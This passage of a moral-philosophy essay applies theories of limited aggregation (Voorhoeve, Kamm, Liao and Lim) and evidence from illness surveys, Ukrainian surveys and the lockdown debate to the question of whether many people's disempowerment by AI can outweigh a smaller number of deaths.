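All these verdicts concern what one person may do for herself, but governments would be choosing between strangers. Parfit raised this difficulty in reply to John Taurek, who had argued that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, we may also save the man's arm rather than the stranger's life. Parfit called the man's permission "agent-relative", meaning that it allows him to save *his own* arm, and the rest of us would not be saving our own. A third party who could save either without sacrifice ought to save the life.

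ARC gives the same answer when there is one person on each side. It uses the personal permission only to decide whether numbers may count. Voorhoeve defends this by appealing to unanimity. When we take up the perspective of each person with a headache, we find that each would have to put the dying person first. When the weaker claims are against losing an arm, each person may insist on her own, so taking up their perspectives leaves the conflict unresolved and we may turn to the greater good. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) takes ARC to rest ultimately on unanimity.

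Schönherr points out that someone who is permitted to save his own arm rather than another person's life can still agree that an official should save the life, because the official's arm isn't at risk. Likewise, Ines is permitted to spend her money on getting away, but she could still accept that a government choosing between her and one dying stranger should help the stranger. If we count that as agreement, everyone agrees about subjection too, and the test no longer separates subjection from a headache. Tomlin notes that a person can believe in personal prerogatives and still favour pure aggregation when deciding whom to save.

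Voorhoeve could answer that the perspectives should reflect what each person may want for herself, before she considers what an official ought to do. This is a coherent way to set up the method, but we can accept that Ines may leave without adopting it. The inference from her choice to the government's therefore needs a separate argument.

Schönherr also asks why irrelevant claims should count for nothing. Even if I may not simply put my headache ahead of your life, I may still be allowed to give it some weight, perhaps by tossing a coin heavily biased in your favour. Ruling out the coin because headaches are irrelevant assumes what the test should explain. Van Gils replies that the test only has to identify the irrelevant claims, and that a separate argument can justify ignoring them, for example that people need a rule they can learn and that settles the matter. That may be enough for headaches,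 but it is a weak reason for giving no weight to a billion people's loss of political control.

It also matters whether we take up the perspectives one at a time or together. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* argues that Voorhoeve departs, without giving a reason, from Nagel's proposal that we view things from everyone's position at once. Suppose that death is a loss of 100 and subjection a loss of 40, and that self-concern allows each person to triple the weight of her own loss. If we take the perspectives one at a time, Ines's claim comes to 120 from her own perspective, against the stranger's 100, so she may press it. If we take both together, the stranger's claim also triples, to 300, and outweighs hers. Subjection would then be irrelevant to death, as would paraplegia, and the result would be anti-aggregation again.

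One reply is that nobody reasons in the second way about her own choices. If Ines had to multiply the stranger's claim by his self-concern before deciding, she could never put her own smaller loss ahead of his larger one, and almost everyone thinks she sometimes may. This explains why her permission takes the form it does. But the verdict on subjection depends on a government having to take the perspectives one at a time, and the reply doesn't show that it must.

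A further problem appears when there are three options. Suppose governments can prevent only one of the following: a million deaths, ten million cases of subjection, or a billion cases of political disempowerment. Assume that disempowerment is relevant to subjection but not to death, and use the invented yearly losses as weights, with 1 for a death, 0.3 for subjection and 0.01 for disempowerment. If only the last two options were available, governments should prevent the disempowerment, by 10 million to 3 million. If they could also prevent the deaths, the claims of the billion would no longer count, and governments should prevent the subjection, by 3 million to 1 million. The billion therefore lose their protection because governments could save the million, even though governments should not choose that option.

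Voorhoeve thinks such patterns are familiar. You may keep your spare room to yourself rather than take in an asylum seeker. If an old acquaintance to whom you owe a long stay then asks to come, you may no longer keep the room empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead. The acquaintance's request changes what you should do even if he doesn't get the room. Van Gils reports an objection from Privitera about the weakest claimants. We asked Marta to stand aside so that dying people could live, but when there are three options, her standing aside helps people like Ines, whose claims have no such priority over hers. Van Gils finds no satisfactory reply and would restrict the view to choices between two groups, though real governments will often have more than two policies to choose from.

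### Halstead's objections

Halstead objects to the whole approach as an ad hoc compromise. In a passage Voorhoeve quotes, Halstead says we could make "an infinite number of modifications" to the aggregative and non-aggregative approaches until they no longer conflict. Voorhoeve replies that a principle gains support from fitting our firmest judgements, which is an appeal to reflective equilibrium.

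That defence is weaker for disempowerment than for medicine. Most readers are sure about headaches and fairly sure about paraplegia, but few have a settled view on whether a billion people's dependence could outweigh a million deaths, so the principle has few judgments to fit. On the other hand, nobody designed the test with AI in mind, so if it separates Ines from Marta, that is some evidence that the distinction is real.

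Halstead's second objection is that the test is circular. We fail to sympathize with the person with a headache only because we compare her one-to-one with the dying person, and we should do that only if the non-aggregative approach is right. Voorhoeve accepts that the test presupposes the merits of one-to-one comparison, and uses it only to explain why some departures from the non-aggregative approach are worse than others.

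That assumption matters more for Marta than it does for anyone with a headache. Someone who thinks that self-government is a good people can only have together will say that we miss it when we look at her alone. Comparing her whole life under each policy counts every effect that her neighbours' losses have on her, but it leaves out anything that belongs to all of them and to no one in particular. Zhang argues that a purely individualist morality can make numbers matter "without directly counting the numbers". Even if that is right, such a morality would still start from the objections each person could make on her own behalf, and Marta, who is safe and comfortable, would have only a weak objection to set against a stranger's death.

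## Stricter and fixed standards of relevance

By Voorhoeve's test, Ines's claim against lifelong subjection counts against a death, but Marta's claim against political disempowerment probably doesn't. Some philosophers who accept the idea of relevance would draw the line elsewhere. Kamm sets a higher standard, which might exclude Ines's claim too. S. Matthew Liao and James Edgar Lim propose a fixed standard, which doesn't depend on what a claim competes with.

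### Kamm on paraplegia and quadriplegia

On Kamm's view, as Voorhoeve reports it, a person who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save someone's life. As long as each person has this duty, no number of sore throats can outweigh the life. Marta's claim fails in the same way. If she ought to pay for the stranger's operation instead of moving to a self-governing country, then each of a billion people in her position ought to do the same, and we may not add up their losses.

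This principle picks out claims to ignore but leaves open which claims to count. Voorhoeve suggests counting every loss that a person has no duty to bear, and Kamm sometimes seems to agree. She suggests that nobody has a duty to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, and wonders whether losses of arms might therefore be added together and weighed against a life. But in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) she argues that even 10,000 people's claims to be cured of paraplegia cannot outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death, because "paraplegia is not relevant to death". She says this even though, on her own view, any one of the 10,000 may save herself from paraplegia and let a stranger die. According to Kelleher, most other philosophers who deny that we should always bring about the best outcome would let one person die to prevent many cases of paraplegia.

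Kamm permits us to help a very large group when each member would lose something close enough to a life, so some losses short of death must count for her. Quadriplegia, the paralysis of all four limbs, is the obvious candidate. Kamm discusses it when criticizing Peter Singer, who compares conditions by asking what trade-offs people would make within their own lives. Suppose everyone would be indifferent between ten years with quadriplegia and five years without a disability. Singer would then treat curing two people of quadriplegia as equal to saving one life, if all three would live for ten years.

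Kamm replies that a person who gives up some of her own years for better ones gets the benefit herself, whereas here one person dies so that two others can move. Singer's method also applies to minor conditions. If a permanently damaged ankle makes life 95% as good, the method implies that we should cure twenty-one ankles rather than save someone who would live another ten years.

Her criticism is about how Singer reaches the total, so it doesn't settle whether quadriplegia is close enough to death to count. But it also applies to our worksheet of claims, because the worksheet expresses losses as fractions of a good year too. By its figures, four unhappy people like Ines lose 72 good years between them, and someone who dies at twenty loses 60. If Kamm is right, this sum cannot make Ines's claim relevant. We could use it at most to measure how much her claim weighs once we have some other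 reason to count it.

### Is Kamm too strict?

Voorhoeve thinks it would be absurd for Britain's National Health Service or the Gates Foundation to save one life rather than prevent 10,000 cases of paraplegia. He also argues that Kamm's own reasoning no longer supports her verdict, because people facing paraplegia, unlike people with sore throats, don't have to put the dying person first.

Kamm can answer the second criticism. A man may keep the medicine that will save his leg even if another patient could use it to save both legs. But if the medicine is publicly owned, Kamm argues, an impartial distributor should give it to the patient who would otherwise lose both legs. So what a person may keep for himself doesn't determine what an official should do, which is close to the objection Parfit made to Taurek. This gives Kamm a reason to reject Voorhoeve's way of completing her principle, but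 no reason to exclude paraplegia in particular. An official who compared people one at a time would also help the dying person before someone facing quadriplegia, and Kamm seems to rely on intuitions about cases to decide how severe harms must be before they may be added up.

Kamm's standard gives paraplegia more weight than it seems to. She imagines two people with paraplegia who each need the same scarce heart medicine to live. The medicine would also cure one person's paraplegia, and Kamm thinks it might be right to save that person. She wouldn't favour a patient because the medicine would also cure their paralysed finger. So paraplegia, like paralysis in one leg, may determine whose life we save.

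Suppose governments could save either of two equally large populations, both living in subjection, and saving the first would also free it. By analogy with the heart case, they could choose the first. But Kamm denies that the heart case shows it would be fair to save someone who was never paralysed ahead of someone who will stay paralysed. Governments that followed her would need a separate argument for saving a free population ahead of a subjected one.

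Kamm may have an exception that answers the charge of absurdity. In a passage Voorhoeve quotes, she says that "macro decisions" might permit us to add up significant lesser losses. Her example is a choice between two research programmes. One would cure a disease that deprives a few people of ten years of life, and the other a disease that withers an arm in many people. Health services and large foundations make many such choices. If the exception covers these choices, Kamm and Voorhoeve may disagree mainly about rescues.

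### Subjection and the scale of the decision

A person with paraplegia can usually still choose her work, her friends and the person she lives with. A person with quadriplegia can make the same choices but needs other people's help to carry out nearly all of them. Ines's body works well, but she needs a system's permission for much the same range of things, and the system often refuses. Her loss is closer to quadriplegia than to paraplegia in how much of her life it affects. It is milder in other ways, since she can dress herself, walk around her district and play the piano at home.

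By Kamm's standard, if subjection is exactly as bad as paraplegia, as assumed in the worksheet, no number of people like Ines could outweigh a death in a rescue. If subjection is instead as bad as quadriplegia in Singer's example, her yearly loss is 0.5 rather than 0.3, so she loses 30 good years rather than 18, and her claim may count. Voorhoeve's test gives the same result with either figure, but the result under Kamm's standard could depend entirely on how bad subjection is compared with these disabilities, and nobody has made that comparison carefully.

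Contentment would probably weaken Ines's claim less for Kamm than for a strict follower of ARC. Kamm writes that how good a life is depends on what the person can do as well as on a satisfied "mood". Daniel can still do nearly everything he could before. As long as his payments arrive, his loss falls well short of paraplegia, and Kamm would probably not count it.

Only some AI policies are large-scale decisions in Kamm's sense. A government that funds safety research or decides which AI systems to license is acting years ahead and for a whole population, much as it does when it funds medical research. But if it has to stop one of two attacks already under way, it is carrying out a rescue. The model case has features of both. It involves an enormous number of people, but a million of them will certainly die if the governments don't help them, and each will lose about sixty years of life, whereas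 the few in Kamm's research example lose only ten.

Scale alone would not be enough for Kamm. In *Pandemic Ethics*, she raises adding up losses across people as a concern about when to open the economy, a decision that affects everyone in a country. According to course notes from Pomona College, she criticizes letting small losses to many people outweigh a large loss to fewer. So if the exception applies to AI policy, it would help Ines, whose loss is at least as bad as a withered arm, but not Marta if people have a duty to bear a loss like hers.

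A government that followed Kamm might therefore count subjection when setting its research budget but ignore it in an emergency a few years later. This result is uncomfortable because the budget may have determined which emergency the government faced.

### Liao and Lim's fixed threshold

For both Voorhoeve and Kamm, a smaller claim counts only if it is close enough to the larger claim it is weighed against. In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) propose the Threshold Approach, which replaces this comparison with a single threshold. Claims above the threshold count against every other claim, including claims to be saved from death, while claims below it never count against claims above it. One attraction of this approach is that it avoids the inconsistencies that can arise when a claim counts in one comparison but not in the next.

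They do not commit to drawing the line in any particular place, but they illustrate the approach with Liao's theory of fundamental conditions. On this theory, a good human life has to include at least some basic activities, such as close relationships, learning about the world, creative work and play, and the enjoyment of beauty. Fundamental conditions are what human beings need to pursue these activities, including goods such as food and water, capacities such as thinking, and options such as having a social life. Two of the capacities are liberty, which is the capacity to choose an act freely, and autonomy, which is the capacity to control the direction of one's life.

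A claim is above the line if it concerns one of these conditions. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb or finger are above the line, while liver spots and hangovers are below it.

Ines's claim is clearly above the line, because a system controls the direction of her life and decides whom she may see. It doesn't matter whether she is content, because the theory concerns what human beings need for a good life rather than how much well-being they have. Liao also thinks people have a right to all the fundamental conditions, even those they don't need to use. So Ines's claim would count even if she would have chosen the same job and friends herself.

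Her grandmother's claim probably counts too, although it was doubtful whether she could refuse subjection at the cost of a young stranger's life. Liao and Lim accept that a condition may have to last for some time before it interferes with basic activities. They would place a single minute of paralysis below the line if it had no serious underlying cause. Being ordered about by a system for one afternoon during a flood would probably fall below the line as well, but eight years is long enough for people to lose their homes and friends.

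Daniel still has everything on the list, but he has no assurance of keeping it. Liao and Lim say that a mild headache is below the line if it comes from eating ice cream too fast, and above it if it is a symptom of a brain tumour. They also suggest that a cut could be above the line because it creates a high enough chance of a dangerous infection. By the same reasoning, Daniel's claim counts if the state is likely enough to stop his payments and leave him without food or a home. If the state is very unlikely to do so, his worry is more like the ice-cream headache. Liao and Lim don't say how high the probability must be.

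### Mayors and Marta

Liao and Lim distinguish basic from non-basic forms of the same capacity. Being able to make some friends is basic, but having the charisma to become the mayor of a city is not. The mayor example concerns a talent, so it doesn't show that political power is also non-basic and that Marta is therefore below the line. Most people couldn't get elected mayor, and this deprives them of nothing they were entitled to. Marta's difficulty is that winning elections in her country doesn't give anyone, however charismatic, the power to decide what the laws say.

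A better reason for placing her below the line is that she can still pursue every basic activity, since she has her friends, her cello pupils and the sea. A lifelong campaigner would probably be below it too, even though politics was the centre of his life, because Liao and Lim distinguish what matters to us as human beings from what matters to us as individuals, such as a career in acting.

They also argue that other theories would put the line in roughly the same place, and that this should make us more confident about it. Their example is Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which covers life, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses, imagination and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. Nussbaum's list would support Ines's claim at least as strongly as Liao's does. Nussbaum divides the last item into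 a material part, which includes being able to hold property, and a political part, which is being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. The political part might also support Marta's claim, since she participates but not effectively.

The difference matters a great deal in the model case. On the worksheet's figures, a billion claims like Marta's add up to as much as ten million deaths, so the governments should spare the billion if her claim is above the line and save the million if it is below. Liao and Lim point to the two lists' agreement about limbs and liver spots, but that agreement gives little guidance about political disempowerment.

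### Does the line let in too much, or too little?

A very bad case of flu is above the line, because it undermines the bodily functions we need for thinking and moving about. So enough such cases can outweigh a death. If someone loses a week of good life to a bad flu, about 3,130 cases would match a death at twenty, since that is the number of weeks in sixty years. Voorhoeve's test would exclude the flu, since nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a week in bed.

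Liao and Lim similarly accept that if a one-inch cut is just serious enough to affect basic health, there is some number of such cuts that we should prevent rather than save a life. This is easier to accept if the cuts might become badly infected, because some of the people we helped would otherwise have died. It is harder to accept if each cut only damages a muscle.

We could move the line higher, and the approach allows for more than one line. But a higher line would exclude more claims completely, and the line already excludes some that seem important. Liao and Lim would save one person's limb rather than give a million people a million dollars each to spend on luxuries, which seems reasonable. If political disempowerment is below the line, however, they would also have to save one person's finger rather than preserve self-government for a billion people. Even someone who agrees that Marta's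 claim is irrelevant to a death may find this hard to believe.

Liao and Lim's preferred version has a stranger consequence. It permits us, but does not require us, to satisfy claims below the line, even when nothing competes with them. You wouldn't have to spare a woman her liver spots even if you could do it by waving a wand. But if Marta is also below the line, governments that could prevent a billion people's political disempowerment without sacrificing anything would have no duty to those people to do it. Liao and Lim describe another version that would require it, but they think it leads to either unfairness or inconsistency when lives are also at stake. It may be better to move Marta above the line, as Nussbaum's list would, and accept that enough people in her position could outweigh a death.

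### Claims on either side of the line

Imagine a hundred towns, each run by a different AI system. In the first town the system overrules 1% of each resident's important decisions, in the second 2%, and so on until the last, where it overrules them all. Residents of the first town are surely below the line and residents of the last are above it. If the line is sharp, it lies between two neighbouring towns, say the thirty-ninth and the fortieth. Governments should then help one resident of the fortieth town rather than everybody in the thirty-ninth.

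Liao and Lim discuss this problem with cuts of 0.9 inches and one inch. They reply that if the longer cut is above the line, it must do something the shorter one doesn't, such as damaging a muscle that the person needs in order to move. This reply works well for bodies, which often stop functioning at a certain point. But it is hard to think of anything a person can do when a system overrules 39% of her decisions but can't do when it overrules 40%.

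Liao and Lim also allow the line to be fuzzy. Claims against cuts shorter than half an inch might be below it, claims against cuts longer than an inch and a half above it, and the rest indeterminate. They compare this with a light that changes slowly from orange to red. A fuzzy line would avoid the absurd choice between neighbouring towns, but would give governments no answer for towns in the indeterminate range. If people lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, many could spend years in that range.

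Vagueness is a problem for Voorhoeve and Kamm too. Liao and Lim ask exactly how long a headache must last, ten seconds or eleven, to be relevant to a lifelong one. But on a comparative standard, neighbouring towns always have claims relevant to each other, so an uncertain boundary causes trouble only when the competing claim is much stronger. With a fixed line, a small mistake about where it lies can make us ignore a million people in favour of one person who is hardly worse off than they are.

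The table shows whether a claim counts against a death under each standard, assuming that the loss begins at age twenty and lasts for life.

| Form of disempowerment | Voorhoeve | Kamm | Liao and Lim | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political disempowerment (Marta) | Probably not | No, if people have a duty to bear it | Probably not by Liao's list; probably yes by Nussbaum's | Yes, if we use Liao's list |
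| Dependence (Daniel) | Borderline | Probably not | Only if he is likely enough to lose food or shelter | No |
| Personal subjection (Ines) | Yes; if she is contented, only if the value of choice counts | Perhaps, if it is as bad as quadriplegia or the decision is large-scale | Yes, contented or not | Partly; the strictest standard may exclude it |

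## What surveys and the lockdown debate show

Voorhoeve, Kamm, and Liao and Lim all rely on judgements about cases, such as the judgement that no number of headaches outweighs a death, and they expect most readers to share them. Surveys can show whether people do. A majority can be wrong about morality, but Voorhoeve defends ARC partly on the grounds that it fits our firmest judgements, so it matters how many people share those judgements. There seems to be no published survey on how people weigh deaths against disempowerment by AI. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about illness, surveys of Ukrainians about the war with Russia, and the debate about pandemic lockdowns.

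### Surveys about illness

Voorhoeve cites an online survey, reported by Rueger in 2015, that presented 532 people with two cases, Death versus Paraplegias and Death versus Headaches. Most respondents (63.9%) thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% thought that neither could, and 4.1% thought that both could. The remaining 0.8% thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death but that no number of cases of paraplegia could.

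Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a mailing list for philosophers. Voorhoeve accepts that they don't represent the public and probably don't even represent philosophers, because people who care about aggregation were more likely to answer. The survey shows little more than that limited aggregation appeals to people beyond the few who have defended it in print.

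Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) later questioned 389 people who roughly resembled the British population. Respondents compared two programmes that would each cure 100 people. One treated a fatal autoimmune disorder, and the other treated either paraplegia or a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. If a respondent chose to treat the fatal disorder, the researchers asked how many people the other programme would have to cure to deserve equal priority. Respondents could answer that no number would be enough.

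For the nail disease, 71% of respondents said no number would be enough, but only 13% said so for paraplegia. Limited aggregation predicts this kind of difference, but only 33% of respondents gave a pair of answers that fits the view. That figure falls to 25% if we exclude people who gave paraplegia and the fatal disorder equal priority because they thought them almost equally bad. About 12% always put lives first, and another 12% aggregated without limit. The other 44% fitted none of these theories, mostly because they gave equal priority to programmes that cured equal numbers of people, even when one condition was clearly worse.

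Limited aggregation was therefore the most popular of the recognised views, but with only about half the support it had among Rueger's respondents. Voorhoeve can still say that it fits common judgements better than unlimited aggregation does, but the claim that it is simply common sense is harder to defend.

Some of the people who gave equal priority may have been avoiding an unpleasant choice. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that others may have agreed with Taurek's view, which permits an official to save either group. About a fifth of respondents gave answers of this kind. If these respondents thought of subjection as they think of paraplegia, they would permit governments to save a million people from subjection rather than a million from death, which ARC forbids.

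Older studies give some idea of when people refuse to let many smaller harms outweigh a few larger ones. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a 1996 study in which Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students about saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 40% said that curing minor cysts could never bring as much benefit, no matter how many were cured, but only 5% said this about benign brain tumours that cause regular, debilitating headaches. In a 2007 study of more than 800 Americans, 40% would always choose to cure ten people of quadriplegia over curing paralysis in one foot, even for a million people. Only 7% would always choose the ten when the alternative was curing up to a million people of paraplegia.

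People seem to become less willing to add up smaller harms as the gap between the harms widens, but they don't all stop at the same point. Few seem to share Kamm's view that no number of paraplegias could outweigh a death. If subjection is as bad as paraplegia, the results give some support to counting Ines's claim. The results give little guidance about Daniel or Marta, because no respondent considered a loss that leaves the body healthy.

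### The outrage in Oregon

In 1990, officials in Oregon unintentionally tested the same judgements when they ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, which outraged the public. Voorhoeve thinks the outrage supports ARC, but the philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees. In *Valuing Health* (2015), Hausman points out that public health systems everywhere treat minor ailments with money that could have saved lives, and that defenders of ARC would have to condemn this. Hardly anyone protests about it, which suggests that few people accept ARC. In Hausman's view, compassion for patients who might die so that others could have their teeth capped explains the outrage in Oregon better than respect for the strongest claim does.

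Voorhoeve replies that treating minor ailments may be consistent with ARC. Treating colds may satisfy a few strong claims, because a cold can turn into a dangerous lung infection. Taxpayers may also pay more towards a health system that treats their own minor ailments, in which case treating them takes nothing from the dying. Such extra funding was unlikely in Oregon, because the people who used Medicaid were not the ones who mainly paid for it. The protests there were about a case in which dental care and life-saving treatment competed for the same money. Voorhoeve also says that ARC, too, is based on compassion, because we have to imagine ourselves in each person's position.

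The reply shows that ARC can explain the outrage, but so can anti-aggregation. Someone who would save one life rather than prevent any number of paraplegias would have been just as angry about the teeth. If Hausman is right that compassion drives such reactions, they may be a poor guide to AI policy. Marta, who lives by the sea and teaches the cello, is much harder to pity than a man dying of appendicitis. The public might be furious with a government that let a million people die to protect a billion like her, whether or not her claim should count.

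The Netherlands has gone further than Oregon by making a form of limited aggregation official. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, its health institute will pay up to €80,000 for each healthy year gained from treating the most severe conditions, and up to €20,000 for the mildest ones it counts. Conditions with a burden below 0.1 a year have no claim on money that could save lives, as the Dutch advisory council had proposed. On the worksheet's figures, this threshold would count Ines's burden when she is unhappy (0.3 a year) but exclude Daniel's (0.05) and Marta's (0.01). However, the worksheet's figures are invented, and the Dutch threshold was meant for illnesses.

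### Ukrainians on foreign rule

Surveys in Ukraine come closer to testing how people weigh self-government against lives. In July 2022, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon presented 1,160 Ukrainians with strategies for fighting Russia (*At any cost*, 2024). They repeated the experiment with 2,580 people in the winter of 2024–25 (*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, 2026). Respondents chose between pairs of strategies that differed at random in how many people would die, how likely a Russian nuclear strike was, how much territory Ukraine would give up and who would govern it. In the deadliest version, 24,000 civilians and 160,000 soldiers would die within a year, and the risk of a nuclear strike would be 45%.

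When respondents could avoid a Russian-controlled government, 76% or 77% did, compared with 79% in 2022. The number of deaths made little difference to their choices unless both strategies had the same political and territorial outcome. Dill and colleagues conclude that Ukrainians reject Russian control categorically and do not trade it off against lives. However, respondents had become somewhat more willing to give up territory or accept neutrality.

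This may not show that most people would count Marta's claim, because a government installed by an invading army threatens much more than people's share in making the laws. Ukrainians might reasonably expect arrests and torture, whereas Marta's private life stays free. They were also deciding how their own country should defend itself, and many were risking their own lives, while the governments in the model case choose between two groups of strangers. Ethnic Russians in Ukraine objected less to a Russian-controlled government, perhaps because they expected to lose less under it.

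Respondents might also have been adding up claims without any limit. Suppose 30 million people would live under the Russian-controlled government. Setting aside the nuclear risk, their claims together outweigh 184,000 deaths if each has more than about 0.006 of the weight of a death (184,000 ÷ 30,000,000). That is less than Marta loses per year of life on the worksheet. So even somebody who thought self-government mattered very little to each person could choose it at every death toll in the experiment. To find out whether people refuse to trade off lives at all, researchers would have to ask about far higher death tolls.

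### Coffee, schools and contagion

The closest real case is pandemic lockdowns, in which governments restricted the liberty of whole populations to prevent a much smaller number of deaths. More than half of the world's people may have been under some form of lockdown in spring 2020. John and Curran (2021), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, argue that we should judge these policies by the complaints individuals could make against them, rather than by cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses.

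John and Curran imagine that officials in Britain have found the benefits of a lockdown to be slightly greater than its costs. A representative of the coffee chain Costa then proves that the costs would be greater if the officials included everybody's irritation at missing their daily coffee. John and Curran think the officials should ignore her, because missing a coffee, unlike missing basic schooling, isn't serious enough to count when lives are at stake. A nine-year-old's complaint that he can't learn arithmetic counts, but his complaint that he can't trade Pokémon cards doesn't, even if he cares more about the cards.

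If a child's lost schooling counts even though he doesn't mind losing it, as in the Pokémon example, Ines's lost control over her life might count even when she is content. John and Curran also suggest that officials could decide which losses are relevant by comparing the complaints people could make against counting a kind of loss with the reasons for counting it. This is a start on the public procedure that Van Gils thinks institutions need, although people who disagree about Marta's claim would probably disagree about these complaints too.

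When claims are relevant to each other, John and Curran allow us to weight them by strength and add them up. Suppose that ending a lockdown would give a million elderly people a complaint of strength 0.4 each, while continuing it would give 500,000 people with undiagnosed cancer a complaint of strength 0.7 each. The totals are 400,000 and 350,000, so the lockdown should continue.

However, John and Curran's main argument for lockdowns depends on self-defence. They compare two policies. In one, the government forces women between 50 and 70 to have breast screening every two years, because the total benefits exceed the total costs. In the other, it confines students to their accommodation during an outbreak, as happened at Manchester Metropolitan University in 2020. The confinement seems easier to justify, even though it is bad for the students and the screening might benefit the women. A woman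 who skips her screening endangers nobody else, while a student who goes out may infect someone. John and Curran say that the students are "vectors" as well as possible victims, and that we may restrict people who threaten others even when this doesn't produce the best overall balance of benefits and costs.

Because nearly everyone can spread the disease in a pandemic, John and Curran start from a strict lockdown for everybody and ask which groups can justify an exemption. Schoolchildren, for example, should go back to school if their complaint against staying at home is stronger than anyone else's complaint against the extra risk of infection.

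None of this helps to justify leaving people disempowered in the model case. The billion don't endanger the million, and Marta harms nobody by voting. If some people used AI to build weapons, self-defence would justify keeping them away from the dangerous systems, but not choosing everyone's home and friends. Accepting lockdowns because people might infect each other doesn't commit us to putting lives ahead of the liberty of people who threaten no one.

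### What lockdowns take away

Kugelberg, like John and Curran, rejects cost-benefit analysis, but thinks they leave out the strongest objection to lockdowns, which is that people have instrumental, representative and symbolic reasons to want to decide for themselves when to leave home. A government that confines them has to show that other considerations outweigh these reasons, and Kugelberg thinks whether they do depends largely on the safeguards the government provides.

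Kugelberg's model is Scanlon's case in which officials must protect a town from hazardous waste. They can warn people and put up fences. If they give everyone a good enough opportunity to avoid the danger, someone who ignores the warnings and gets hurt has no complaint against the policy. A pandemic is harder because people can also harm others, so the government may need to punish those who go out. It must then tell people what the law is and make it possible to live a satisfactory life within it. Stopping someone from doing wrong doesn't deprive him of anything that matters morally, but lockdowns also forbid work, parties and other normally innocent things. Kugelberg therefore thinks governments must also offer economic, social, cultural and psychological support.

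Kugelberg doubts that objections to reasonable short-term lockdowns in fairly well-ordered democracies would succeed if people receive such support. That conclusion doesn't extend to permanent disempowerment. Daniel's payments are the kind of economic support Kugelberg asks for, but they come from the same system that has power over him. Ines has food and a good doctor, but she would still have no say in whom she lives with. Support can make it easier to bear losing such choices for a few months, but it can't replace them over sixty years.

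Bognar (2024), in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, argues that we should keep cost-benefit analysis. One objection to limited aggregation concerns small harms that recur. Suppose that without a strict lockdown, each old person risks losing 5 units of well-being by dying. With the lockdown, each of a larger number of young people runs a similar risk of losing 0.1 units a year for 49 years, through lower earnings or repeated depression. A loss of 0.1 seems irrelevant to a loss of 5, so the lockdown should go ahead. But over 49 years these losses add up to 4.9 units, almost as much as an old person would lose by dying. Bognar thinks that defenders of relevance must either let irrelevant harms outweigh deaths or ignore people who lose nearly as much as the dead.

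Defenders of relevance can answer that the young person's claim is against the whole loss of 4.9, which is clearly relevant. Bognar replies that they would then be adding up small harms just as cost-benefit analysis does. But they would be adding them up within one person's life, as we did for gradual disempowerment, and limited aggregation allows that.

Bognar also considers whether the complaints of the young are weaker because they will adapt. People can adapt by finding worthwhile new aims or by expecting less, and Bognar thinks it is wrong to impose a burden on people because they will get used to it. This objection applies directly to Ines if she is content because she has stopped imagining any other life, but less clearly if she would have liked her work and friends anyway.

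Bognar's second objection is to John and Curran's starting point. If everyone who might infect others is liable to confinement, the objection goes, we should start from a lockdown whenever there is a common cold, and kindergartens would never open. Bognar thinks governments should instead start with the least restrictive policy and justify each further restriction. Defenders of relevance could accept Bognar's view, because ARC doesn't depend on where John and Curran start. They could also follow Kamm, who suggested in correspondence with Bognar that a harm can be irrelevant when we choose whom to aid but relevant when we impose it.

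Even if we presume in favour of liberty, we still don't know how much a loss of liberty weighs. Bognar asks how bad it is to be unable to travel more than five kilometres from home, as in Melbourne in 2020, and doubts that anyone can put a figure on it. The worksheet's 0.3 for subjection is open to the same doubt. Cost-benefit analysis avoids putting a figure on liberty by counting the economic costs of restrictions and then favouring the freer policy when the totals are close. This might work for lockdowns, which usually make people poorer. But AI could make Marta's country much richer while its citizens lost control of it. The analysis would then show a gain, and the presumption in favour of liberty would be the only argument for keeping people in control.

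### Freedom on both sides

Oberman (2022), in *Freedom and Viruses*, argues that liberty is at stake on both sides of the lockdown debate, which we have so far treated as a conflict between life and liberty. On the view that other people make us unfree when they prevent us from acting, viruses restrict freedom too, because people spread them. Someone who dies of an infection loses the freedom to do everything she would have done in the rest of her life. Oberman calls death the most severe restriction of freedom, because even prisoners and slaves can still do some things, and points out that lockdowns, unlike death, are temporary.

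The argument applies to the model case if human actions cause the million deaths. We then can't defend the billion by saying that freedom matters more than staying alive, because the million would lose all their freedom too. This supports treating a claim against death as stronger than any claim against disempowerment. Ines's claim can still be relevant, because a smaller loss of freedom can be close enough to a total one.

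Oberman's point about time makes disempowerment look worse than a lockdown. Suppose that three months of strict lockdown are as bad as three months of Ines's life. By the worksheet's figure, a locked-down person loses 0.075 of a good year, and Ines loses 18 good years, 240 times as much. Someone could consistently think that no number of three-month lockdowns outweighs a death but that enough cases of lifelong subjection do. John and Curran say that lockdown could never be a permanent policy, because health is valuable for what it lets us do. That is a good reason for a population not to give up everything else for ever to protect its own health, but it is a weaker reason when, as in the model case, the people who would die are not the ones who would lose their liberty.

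Marta's case is different because her daily life is freer than it would be in even a mild lockdown, but she has no way to change the people or systems in charge. Citizens under lockdown in a democracy could protest, go to court or vote the government out, and the government could lift the restrictions when vaccines arrived. If Marta's rulers decided to confine her, she couldn't effectively challenge them in any of these ways.

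This difference matters most on Pettit's republican view of freedom, which holds that we are unfree when someone has unchecked power over us. Oberman points out that an infectious person has such power over a vulnerable one. An elderly man who has to walk through a group of young people to reach a supermarket depends on where they choose to stand. A lockdown replaces their private decisions with a public one, and if the government is properly accountable, republicans need not think the lockdown makes anyone less free. Oberman worries that their view supports lockdowns too readily, even where people would keep their distance voluntarily.

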